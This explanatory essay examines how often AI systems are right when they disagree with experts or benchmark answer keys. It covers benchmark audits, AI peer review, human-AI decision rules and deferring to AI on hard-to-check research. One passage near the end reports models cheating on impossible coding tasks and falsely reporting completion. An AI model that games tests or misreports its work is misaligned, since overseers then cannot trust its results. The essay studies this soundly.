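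GPQA Diamond has 198 difficult science questions. GPT-6 Astra has the highest score listed in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, 96.3%, so it disagrees with the answer key on only about seven questions. A few bad questions could account for most of those disagreements. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports a manual check of three suspicious questions. One had independent support for a different answer, one was ambiguous, and one listed the same wrong option twice. Three questions are too few to tell whether the AI or the key is usually right in the remaining disagreements.

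### Audits of harder benchmarks

Audits of newer and harder benchmarks have found many more flaws. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers a set of 500 programming tasks with automated tests as the answer key. Three experts had reviewed each task before the set came out in 2024. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers SWE-Bench Pro, which the company had recommended as a replacement.

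In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists examine six benchmarks, including the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of 2,500 expert-written questions. In *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues used experts and AI models to review all of HLE. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports corrections to a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems.

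| Benchmark | What the auditors checked | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 didn't solve consistently | 59% seriously flawed |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 286 of 731 tasks, flagged by an automated filter | 249 broken, according to engineers |
| HLE, physics | 98 of 202 questions, on which GPT-5.6-Sol failed every attempt | 86 flawed questions or answers, 4 grading errors, 8 model errors |
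| HLE, all subjects | All 2,500 questions | 668 valid as released, 1,143 revised, 689 uncertain |
| FrontierMath | The whole set | Errors in 42% of problems |

Epoch AI had originally estimated that 7% of FrontierMath problems were erroneous. That difference matters a great deal to anyone using the calculation above. For a model that is wrong on 20% of questions, a key that is wrong on 7% would be at fault in 23% of disagreements, and a key that is wrong on 42% would be at fault in 74%. (Some of the corrected problems probably had the right answer but an unclear question, so 74% is too high.)

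### A flawed question doesn't make the AI right

The physics audit included four of the benchmarks in its overall count of errors. Of 250 questions on which a benchmark had marked GPT-5.6-Sol wrong, the physicists attributed 143 to errors in the benchmark's materials, 95 to its grading and only 12 to the model. These three categories don't show that the AI was right in 95% of its disagreements with the answer keys.

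In the 95 grading errors, the model and the answer key agreed. In one problem about balls tied together with a rope, the model gave the tension as P/(3√6) and the key gave it as √6P/18. These are equal, but the grading software compared how the expressions were written and gave the model no credit. Excluding these errors leaves 155 real disagreements, and the model was wrong in at least 12 of them (8%).

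In some of the other 143, the model was plainly right. For example, one HLE question asks for the ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos θ. The key gives −√2, which must be wrong because neither quantity can be negative. The reviewer confirmed the model's answer of 2 − √2.

Other questions had no single right answer. A problem on CritPt, one of the two benchmarks outside the overall count, asked for an energy without specifying which of two common conventions to use, which give energies that differ by a factor of four. The physicists counted a case as a benchmark error as soon as they found such a flaw, so the 143 are only cases in which the model may have been right.

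The same caution applies to code. One SWE-bench Verified task has a test that requires a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the task description. A program that uses another name will fail whether or not it is correct, so failing a bad test like this one is not evidence that the program works.

A model can also pass a broken task. Engineers judged 249 of the 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks to be broken. The best models pass about 80% of all the tasks and fail only about 144, so they must pass at least 105 of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete program passes.

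SWE-Bench Pro provides one direct measure of AI-assisted checking. An automated filter contradicted the benchmark by flagging 286 tasks as possibly broken. Five engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own opinion before looking at the automated analysis, and upheld 249 of the flags (87%). They didn't review the tasks that the filter had passed, so this figure doesn't show how many broken tasks it missed.

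### How auditors choose the questions

Most of these audits looked for flaws where models had failed, and some looked only where a model had failed repeatedly. For the physics questions in HLE, GPT-5.6-Sol got up to five attempts, and physicists reviewed a question only if all five answers failed to match the benchmark's. This removes questions the model gets right only some of the time, so a larger share of the remaining questions are flawed.

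The model's later scores show the effect. On the 116 physics questions that remained after the audit, it was right 78.7% of the time, or about 25 wrong answers per attempt. Before the audit, the benchmark marked about 107 of the model's 202 answers wrong in each attempt. Roughly 23% of those rejections were therefore on questions the physicists considered sound, compared with 12% of the rejections they reviewed.

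Removing flawed questions only from the model's failures is also a form of discrepant analysis, the laboratory practice of rechecking only the specimens on which two tests differ. Before the audit, the model had matched the key at least once on 104 of the 202 questions, or 51%. Discarding 86 of its 98 failures at random, without reading them, would have raised that figure to 90%. The evidence that the discarded questions were bad is therefore what the physicists found when they read them, not the higher score after the audit.

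Ansari and colleagues avoided this problem on two of their six benchmarks by reviewing questions regardless of the model's answers. In a set of 50 questions about condensed matter, the physics of solids and liquids, they found flaws in 30, repaired 29 and dropped one. GPT-5.6-Sol's score then rose from 61% to 87%. This is better evidence that flawed questions had hidden much of the model's ability, although the repairs depended on expert judgment.

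A benchmark's construction can concentrate errors in the same way. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the paper that describes HLE, explains that its creators rejected questions if AI models gave the same answer as the question writer. The remaining questions were those on which the models and the writer disagreed.

Suppose experts write 1,000 questions and give the wrong answer to 30 of them, and the models used as a filter are wrong on 10%. The filter keeps 97 questions on which the expert was right and the model wrong, and 27 on which the expert was wrong and the model right, so the share of wrong expert answers rises from 3% to 22%. The share rises much less if the models fail many of the questions the experts answered correctly. HLE's true error rate is uncertain, but Ansari and colleagues cite a FutureHouse audit whose title puts the share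 of chemistry and biology answers that are likely wrong at about 30%.

### Models that learn the key's mistakes

Some disagreements disappear because a model has seen the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its auditors considered almost impossible from the descriptions. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description didn't clearly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled the setting from the software's release notes.

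In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land (2026) examined reward models, which score other models' answers during training. One reward model agreed with 78% of the labels that the audit had identified as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. Land considers this consistent with the model having seen the benchmark or been tuned too closely to it.

A model that has memorised an answer key agrees with it even where the key is wrong. This removes disagreements in which the model might have been right if it had worked out the answer itself. Judging the model by its remaining disagreements will therefore underrate it, even though memorisation inflates its overall score.

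### When several models agree against the key

If many models independently reject the key's answer and choose the same alternative, the key is worth rechecking. *From Small to Large* (2026) estimated how often such keys are wrong. It tested twelve models on medical questions and then had Claude Opus 5.5 examine 612 answer keys. Claude didn't see the models' answers and chose its own answer before judging each key.

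On 94 of the questions that all twelve models missed, at least eight of them chose the same answer. Claude found something wrong with 59 of those questions (63%) and chose the models' answer in 45 (48%). It found problems with only 60 of 445 questions (13%) on which the leading models disagreed. But Claude may share the other models' mistakes, and no clinician had yet reviewed its verdicts.

Human checks confirm that this kind of evidence is useful but not conclusive. Land's statistical method flags questions on which the pattern of right and wrong answers across models is odd. Of the questions it flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of those it didn't flag. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to nine benchmarks, and up to 84% of the questions sent to experts were flawed.

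A cruder rule did much worse. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistics exams, rechecked every multiple-choice question on which at most one model had matched the answer key. It found two errors in the keys, both in the same exam. The other questions were hard, depended on an image, or referred to another question the models couldn't see. Models often fail together for reasons other than a wrong key, and *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* warns that even when they all choose the same answer, they may share a gap in their knowledge or have misread the question in the same way.

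### AI reviews of scientific papers

Scientific papers have no answer key, so for *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to judge individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms, some from the papers' original reviewers and some from three AI models. The models read the manuscripts as they stood before peer review, and could inspect the data and code and search the web, except for the publishers' sites.

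The scientists first decided whether each criticism was correct, meaning that the problem existed and the reviewer had stated it clearly. If so, they judged whether it was significant and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence:

| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
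| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI models made more false criticisms than the best human reviewers, but the AI models' correct criticisms were more often important. An author choosing which comments to read first might prefer GPT-5.2's review, while an editor who wanted to avoid false criticisms would prefer the best human's. The humans could make any number of criticisms, but each AI model was limited to five, which may have helped it avoid trivial points.

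The closest thing to a disagreement in this study is a problem that an AI reported and no human reviewer mentioned. About 26% of the AI criticisms were of this kind. Of these, 81.8% were correct, compared with 84.4% of the criticisms that a human had also made, and 48.1% were correct, significant and well supported.

This is a good record, but a reviewer who doesn't mention a problem isn't necessarily denying that it exists, and may have thought it too minor to include. The study also can't show how often the AI models were right when they didn't mention a problem that a human had raised, because the limit of five forced them to leave things out.

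The base rate also helps explain the high figure. Almost any manuscript has real weaknesses, especially before peer review, so a critic who looks for one will usually find it. In cancer screening, by contrast, very few people have cancer, so most lone warnings are false.

The scientists' verdicts were not very consistent either. A second scientist rated 908 of the criticisms and agreed with the first about whether they were correct in 85.8% of cases. Because both accepted most criticisms, they would have agreed on about 80% by chance. The published figures imply that when one scientist rejected a criticism, the other accepted it about two-thirds of the time, so some of the AI criticisms counted as wrong here would have counted as right with a different judge.

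Kim and colleagues also report that most incorrect AI criticisms came from lacking knowledge of a subfield's conventions, losing track of material spread across a long paper and its supplements, or exaggerating minor issues. An AI's objection to a method that is standard in a narrow field is therefore a weaker reason for doubt than a mismatch it finds between two numbers, which anyone can check.

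A second AI's agreement is weaker evidence that a criticism is correct than a second human's would be. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism in 21% of the pairs of criticisms compared, against about 3% for two human reviewers. Some of this overlap comes from the AIs noticing the same real problems, but some could come from sharing the same misunderstandings.

None of these figures applies directly to an AI that reports an error in a published result. Suppose 2% of published calculations contain a serious error, and an AI flags 90% of those and 5% of the sound ones. In 1,000 calculations, it would correctly flag 18 and wrongly flag 49, so it would be right 27% of the time when it contradicted the authors. If half of the calculations contained a serious error, the same AI would be right 95% of the time. To find the real figure, researchers would have to run an AI on a random sample of published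 papers and have specialists check every error it reported.

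## Using the estimate in a new disagreement

The measured rate at which AI is right when it disagrees with experts is an average over past disagreements. Someone facing a new disagreement usually knows something that makes it different from the average case, and also has to decide what to do.

### From an average to one case

In the 1,000-case example, the AI was right in 20 of its 60 disagreements with the panel, so its starting chance of being right in a new one is one third. Elga's rule is to take the circumstances into account too. Suppose the AI had stated high confidence in 60% of the disagreements it won and 20% of those it lost:

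| | AI right | Panel right | AI's chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI highly confident | 12 | 8 | 60% |
| AI less confident | 8 | 32 | 20% |

Multiplying odds gives the same result. The odds that the AI is right start at 1 to 2. High confidence is three times as common when the AI is right as when it is wrong (60% against 20%), so the odds become 3 to 2, or a 60% chance. This works for any circumstance recorded in past disagreements, such as whether the expert had examined the patient. The counts here are small, so the result is imprecise.

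Both rates have to come from disagreements alone. Suppose the AI in the example stated 95% confidence in each of its 1,000 answers. Since 950 were correct, its stated confidence would match how often it was right, which makes it perfectly calibrated. It would still be right in only a third of its disagreements.

Combining two circumstances takes more care. Suppose the panel was hesitant in 50% of the disagreements the AI won and 25% of those it lost. Multiplying by 3 for the AI's confidence and by 2 for the panel's hesitation raises the AI's odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. But if the panel tends to hesitate in the same cases where the AI is confident, its hesitation adds little information, and the true figure is closer to 60%. With enough data, it is safer to count how many of the disagreements with both features the AI won.

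In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) show how much an AI's confidence can matter. Their AI checked whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. It judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of usable answers that matched the most common one. It was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of online workers. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the workers. These accuracies imply that the AI was right in at most 42% of its disagreements with the workers on the low-confidence sentences, and in roughly 70% or more on the rest.

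Following the workers on those 280 sentences and the AI on the rest gave an accuracy of 89.3%. The researchers picked the 62% cutoff from those that worked best on these sentences, so the gain would probably be slightly smaller on new ones.

An AI's stated confidence helps only if it tends to be higher when the AI is right. Li and Steyvers call this tendency metacognitive sensitivity in *Beyond Accuracy* (a different paper from the study of statistics exams with the same main title). Developers can often fix poor calibration by rescaling the confidence figures, but rescaling doesn't make them better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

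A less accurate AI can therefore be more useful. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time, regardless of how confident the AI is. One AI is right 75% of the time and always equally confident, so it is best to follow it every time, which gives 75% accuracy. Another AI is right only 70% of the time, but it reports high confidence in 60% of cases and is right in 90% of those. Following this AI when it is confident and the person otherwise gives 82% accuracy.

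### What a second opinion adds

In Berger and colleagues' data, a person and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. An independent second person sided with the AI 71% of the time when the AI was right and 53% of the time when it was wrong. A vote for the AI is therefore only about 1.3 times as likely when the AI is right as when it is wrong. If the AI starts with a one-third chance of being right, a vote for it raises that chance to about 40% and a vote against it lowers the chance to about 24%, so the experts remain more likely to be right either way.

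Berger and colleagues compared this tiebreaker with the more common arrangement, in which one person sees the AI's advice and makes the final decision. People who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right. They rejected it in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. The table applies these rates to the pooled data and to the 1,000-case example:

| Who decides a disagreement | Right in the pooled data (AI right in 62%) | Right if the AI is right in one third |
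|---|---|---|
| Always the AI | 62% | 33% |
| Always the first person or panel | 38% | 67% |
| A second person, as tiebreaker | 62% | 55% |
| The first person, after seeing the AI's answer | 52% | 65% |

The tiebreaker was more accurate than advice in all ten data sets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points over all cases. But in the pooled figures it did no better than always following the AI, which doesn't require a second person. And if the AI is right in only a third of disagreements, the tiebreaker does worse than advice, assuming people behave the same way. Neither method beats always following the side with the better record.

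Berger and colleagues give two reasons why advice worked poorly. People were bad at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, and they changed their minds too rarely given that the AI was usually more accurate. When they kept their own answer, the AI was still right about 57% of the time. The second problem should be easier to fix. On one task, spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%, so they could have matched or beaten the tiebreaker just by accepting more advice.

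Accuracy also depends on who breaks the tie. When the tiebreaker was among the most accurate third of participants, accuracy was 6 to 17 points higher than with AI advice, and the gain was largest for the weakest first judges. Accuracy was 1 to 3 points lower than with AI advice when the tiebreaker came from the bottom third. A hospital could reserve its best diagnosticians for disagreements, but in these data sets it would still need them in 22% to 49% of cases.

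*Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (Kempt and Nagel, 2021) proposes a "rule of disagreement" for diagnosis. A doctor can use an AI as the second opinion and needs to do nothing more if it confirms the diagnosis, but has to get another doctor's opinion if the AI contradicts it.

The argument is mainly about responsibility. A doctor who overrides a second opinion should be able to justify that decision, which is hard when the opinion came from an AI that gave no reasons. Another doctor can explain their opinion and respond to the first doctor's reasons.

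The rule may achieve this even if the second opinion barely changes the probabilities. Doctors often make the same errors, so a second doctor adds more by examining the patient or ordering a new test than by looking at the same scan. Kempt and Nagel also acknowledge, in a short summary of their paper, the risk that doctors will look at the AI's answer first and fit their own diagnosis to it. One of their remedies is software that responds only after the doctor has made a diagnosis.

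### How the harm of each mistake changes the decision

The side more likely to be right isn't always the one to follow. Suppose the AI has a chance *p* of being right. Following it when it is wrong does harm *C*₁, and following the experts when they are wrong does harm *C*₂.

1. Following the AI has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*C*₁.
2. Following the experts has an expected harm of *pC*₂.
3. The first is smaller when *p* is greater than *C*₁/(*C*₁ + *C*₂).

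If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If an AI reports cancer, the experts don't, and a missed cancer is 20 times as bad as a needless test, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. A one-third chance that the AI is right is far above that, so the patient should have the test even though the experts are probably right.

When the experts report cancer and the AI doesn't, wrongly following the AI means missing a cancer. Skipping the test is then justified only if the AI has a more than 95% chance of being right. Both thresholds give the same policy of testing whenever the chance of cancer is above about 5%, whoever reported it.

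We can also use the rule to calculate how much worse one error must be than the other for a policy to make sense. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial, doctors found cancer in 1.0% of the women flagged only by the AI. If that was the true rate, recalling all of these women would make sense only if a missed cancer were at least 99 times as bad as a needless recall.

People can reasonably disagree about the ratio. The patient in Pozzi and colleagues' example, who has had bad experiences with blood thinners, may give more weight to the risk of bleeding than the average patient. The harms should also reflect what happens after a mistake. Missing a tumour that the next screening will catch in time is less harmful than missing one that will spread before then.

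The threshold also determines how precise the estimate has to be. If an AI's long-run share is probably between 13% and 30%, more data wouldn't change the decision at a threshold of 5% or 50%, but it could at a threshold of 25%.

### Testing further or leaving the question open

A test that would settle the disagreement is worth doing if it would do less harm than the expected harm of the better immediate choice, whether that is following the experts or the AI. Suppose either mistake would do 10 units of harm and the AI has a one-third chance of being right. Following the experts is then the better immediate choice, with an expected harm of 3.3 units, so a conclusive test is worthwhile if it would do less harm than that, including any harm from delay.

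A less conclusive check is worthwhile only if its result could change the decision. The second opinion described above moves the AI's chance of being right from 33% to either 24% or 40%. If the threshold is 50%, both results fall below it, so the opinion wouldn't change the decision.

The same opinion is useful if the threshold is one third, as it is when wrongly following the experts does 2 units of harm and wrongly following the AI does 1. Over the 60 disagreements, always following the experts would do 40 units of harm, and so would always following the AI, while following the second person's vote would do about 33. Each opinion therefore prevents about 0.12 units of harm on average, and is worth getting if the burden of getting it is smaller than that.

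Someone who only has to form a belief can leave the question open and report that the AI has a one-third chance of being right. That often isn't possible when a decision requires action, because doing nothing may be what one side recommended. If an AI recommends blood thinners and an expert advises against them, a doctor who delays the decision is following the expert's advice in the meantime.

Pozzi and colleagues nonetheless argue that people shouldn't always try to resolve a disagreement. They suggest that people can instead use both sides' views to make small adjustments and watch the results. This works best when each step can be reversed and useful information will arrive before the delay does serious harm. For example, a lender whose AI and loan officer disagree about an applicant could offer a smaller loan and see whether the applicant repays it.

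### When people improve on both sides by choosing between them

Ideally, a person who hears both answers would follow the AI when it is right and the expert when the expert is right. Campagner and colleagues work out when such decisions are more accurate than either side alone. If the decision-maker accepts every answer on which the two sides agree, two conditions are both necessary and sufficient:

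- **Human correction:** when the final decision follows the human against the AI, it is right more often than wrong.
- **Algorithmic correction:** when the final decision follows the AI against the human, it is right more often than wrong.

The first condition determines whether the final decisions beat the AI. When the decision-maker follows the AI, the result is the same as the AI's, so the final decisions can only improve on the AI in cases where the decision-maker follows the human. By the same reasoning, the second condition determines whether the final decisions beat the human.

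For the paper's seven clinical data sets, the counts show how often clinicians were right when they kept their own first diagnosis in a disagreement and when they switched to the AI's:

| Data set | Right when they kept their answer | Right when they switched to the AI's | Beat both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 202 of 440 (46%) | 46 of 67 (69%) | No |
| ECG | 71 of 173 (41%) | 71 of 83 (86%) | No |
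| Spinal X-rays | 45 of 54 (83%) | 38 of 43 (88%) | Yes |
| Endoscopy, bleeding potential | 410 of 1,059 (39%) | 376 of 451 (83%) | No |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 336 of 686 (49%) | 184 of 245 (75%) | No |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 494 of 839 (59%) | 174 of 315 (55%) | Yes |
| Colorectal endoscopy | 954 of 1,205 (79%) | 827 of 1,367 (60%) | Yes |

In every data set, clinicians who switched to the AI's answer were usually right. The four failures all came from clinicians who kept their own answer when they should have switched. Campagner and colleagues describe a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Clinicians in those four data sets seem to have had the opposite problem, since they kept their own answer in 68% to 87% of disagreements.

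The first condition is also harder to meet when the AI has a good record. If the AI is right in 68% of disagreements, clinicians who choose at random when to keep their own answers will be right in only 32% of the cases where they keep them. They need to be quite good at recognising the AI's mistakes to be right in half of those cases. All three successes were in data sets where the clinicians had been more accurate than the AI to begin with.

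A simple rule, such as following whichever side is more confident, cannot safely replace the person. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that any fixed rule for turning the two sides' stated probabilities into a yes or no will sometimes be less accurate than the worse of the two, unless it essentially always follows the same side. This holds even if both sides are perfectly calibrated.

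Here is an example with 100 yes-or-no cases:

| Cases | AI's stated chance of "yes" | Expert's stated chance of "yes" | Cases where "yes" is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 90% | 90% | 72 |
| 8 | 90% | 40% | 0 |
| 8 | 40% | 90% | 0 |
| 12 | 40% | 40% | 8 |

Suppose the AI and the expert each give "yes" a 90% probability in 80 cases, of which 72 are "yes", and a 40% probability in the other 20, of which 8 are "yes". Both are perfectly calibrated, and each is right in 84 of the 100 cases. But they disagree in 16 cases, and the more confident side is wrong in all of them, so following it gives only 76 correct answers. Someone who had checked past disagreements would know to follow the less confident side, which gives 92.

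The theorem concerns the worst case, and following confidence often works well, as it did for Jain and colleagues. But they had a set of checked answers to confirm that it worked on their task. Peng and colleagues explain that successful methods for combining judgments rely either on independent errors or on data about how the two sides' answers relate to each other and to the truth. A count of who was right in past disagreements is an example of such data.

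The theorem allows one exception, for following a calibrated judge who is completely certain. Peng and colleagues suggest giving one side the main responsibility and letting the other overrule only obvious errors. Meehl's broken-leg example is similar.

Separate software that decides whether to follow the AI or the expert needs to know where each is better, as Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) show in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*. It can't fully know this if the expert relies on information the software doesn't have, such as what a patient said during an examination. Asking experts to record whether they had such information would at least make it possible to count how often that information led them to the right answer.

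### A new version of the AI, or new patients

An update to the AI can make a measured share out of date, and the AI's new overall accuracy isn't enough to correct it. Suppose the AI in the 1,000-case example gets one of two updates while the panel stays the same. The first update fixes half of the AI's errors, both those it shared with the panel and those it made alone. The second makes the AI more like the panel, so that it makes fewer errors of its own but repeats more of the panel's:

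| Version | Accuracy | Disagreements | AI right in disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 60 | 20 (33%) |
| Half of its errors fixed | 97.5% | 45 | 25 (56%) |
| More like the panel | 96% | 20 | 5 (25%) |

Both updates make the AI more accurate, but the second lowers the share of disagreements in which it is right. Errors in the reference standard also matter more as models improve.

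A hospital can remeasure the share with little extra work by running the new version on cases it has already checked. If the new version still contradicts the experts on an old yes-or-no disagreement, the earlier verdict applies. The hospital only needs to check cases where the new version contradicts the experts and the old one didn't. This doesn't work if the developer trained the new version on those already checked cases.

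The hospital also needs to recheck circumstances such as the AI's confidence, because the new version may be confident in different cases. Staff may also need time to adjust to it. Nalisnick and colleagues cite an experiment in which a better AI model made the human-AI team perform worse.

A team's record from its first month with an AI may be a poor guide to its second year, even if the AI doesn't change, because the team's own accuracy may improve with practice. Jain and colleagues found that showing workers an AI's search results and evidence, without its verdict, improved their accuracy at first. As the workers got better with practice, this stopped helping, and showing them the AI's verdicts made them less accurate.

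For a new group of patients, the first correction is for the base rate. In the Singapore mammography data, this correction lowered the share of disagreements with consultants in which the AI was right from 55% to 18%. Reweighting can't correct for a different scanner or less experienced radiologists. If these differ, a hospital can give the old record less weight and add its own results as they come in. Suppose it counts each of the 60 old disagreements as one fifth of a case, which makes the old record 4 correct in 12. If the AI is then right in 18 of the first 30 disagreements at the new hospital, the combined estimate is 22 in 42, or 52%. The one fifth is a judgment about how similar the two settings are, but it matters less as new cases accumulate. If the AI were right in 180 of 300 new disagreements, the estimate would be 59%, close to the new hospital's own 60%.

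### Questions with no past record

The hardest case is a research question where nobody can yet check who is right and no similar disagreement has been settled. The only settled disagreements available may come from other fields, such as mathematics or programming, where answers are easier to check.

AI safety researchers have discussed this problem because they may want AI systems to do research that humans can't easily check. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes several ways to extend a track record to questions that are hard to check. Researchers could test an AI in a field that humans understand well, such as string theory, after removing the known results from its training data. They could also see whether it reproduces an organisation's unpublished findings, or test its forecasts of events it hasn't seen.

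The essay also suggests measuring how performance changes as tasks get longer and harder to check. Suppose an AI is right in 70% of the disagreements that take an hour to settle, 60% of those that take a day and 50% of those that take a month. For a question that would take years to settle, the trend, which suggests a figure below 50%, is a more sensible starting point than the 60% average.

The case for extrapolating from checked questions to open ones is that many of the same skills matter in both. An AI that notices hidden assumptions and weighs evidence well in one field may well do so in another. We also have to extrapolate from experts' records, because nobody has checked their answers to the open question either.

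Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, argue against assuming that a skill carries over to questions whose answers nobody can check, since nobody can measure whether it has. There is also reason to expect that it won't, because training can reward an AI for being right on checkable tasks but may reward it for convincing human judges on others. The mistakes that remain will then tend to be ones that humans don't notice. If so, an AI's persuasive argument against the experts is weaker evidence than the same argument would be in a field where people could test it.

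Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI's success at writing doesn't show that its skills carry over to questions where human judgment is poor. Writing has no clear right answers, but people can judge it fairly reliably, so training on their feedback works. Bowkis and colleagues also cite evidence that models behave worse when a task is too hard. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of samples.

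Earlier experiments also give some reason for caution. *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) tested reward models on 69 changes in the type of task. The models didn't learn by default to judge whether an answer followed the instructions, and instead favoured answers that resembled internet text. This shows that skills can fail to carry over, but the models are now old, so it doesn't show how often this happens with current systems.

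Redwood Research accepts much of the difficulty, warning in its essay that checking a years-long project may itself take years and that, in fields such as philosophy, extra effort may not produce a reliable answer. The two sides also partly agree on what to test. Bowkis and colleagues recommend using research problems that humans solved after the AI's training cutoff, though these may be easier than the problems that remain open.

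Breaking a large question into smaller ones can make parts of it checkable, but someone still has to combine the results. Bowkis and colleagues warn that this is easy to get wrong when the parts depend on one another. Suppose an AI has a one-third chance of being right and offers ten arguments, each twice as likely to hold up if the AI is right as if it is wrong. If the arguments are independent and all hold up, its chance of being right rises to 99.8%. If all ten depend on the same assumption, and so hold up or fail together, they count as one argument, and its chance rises only to 50%.

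With no record to rely on, a wide range is more honest than a single figure, and it is precise enough if all of it falls on one side of the threshold for acting. If the AI's chance of being right could be anywhere from 20% to 70%, an inexpensive experiment with a threshold of 5% is worth running. An irreversible step has a threshold of 95% if taking it when the AI is wrong would do 19 times as much harm as forgoing it when the AI is right, so the same range would not justify it.
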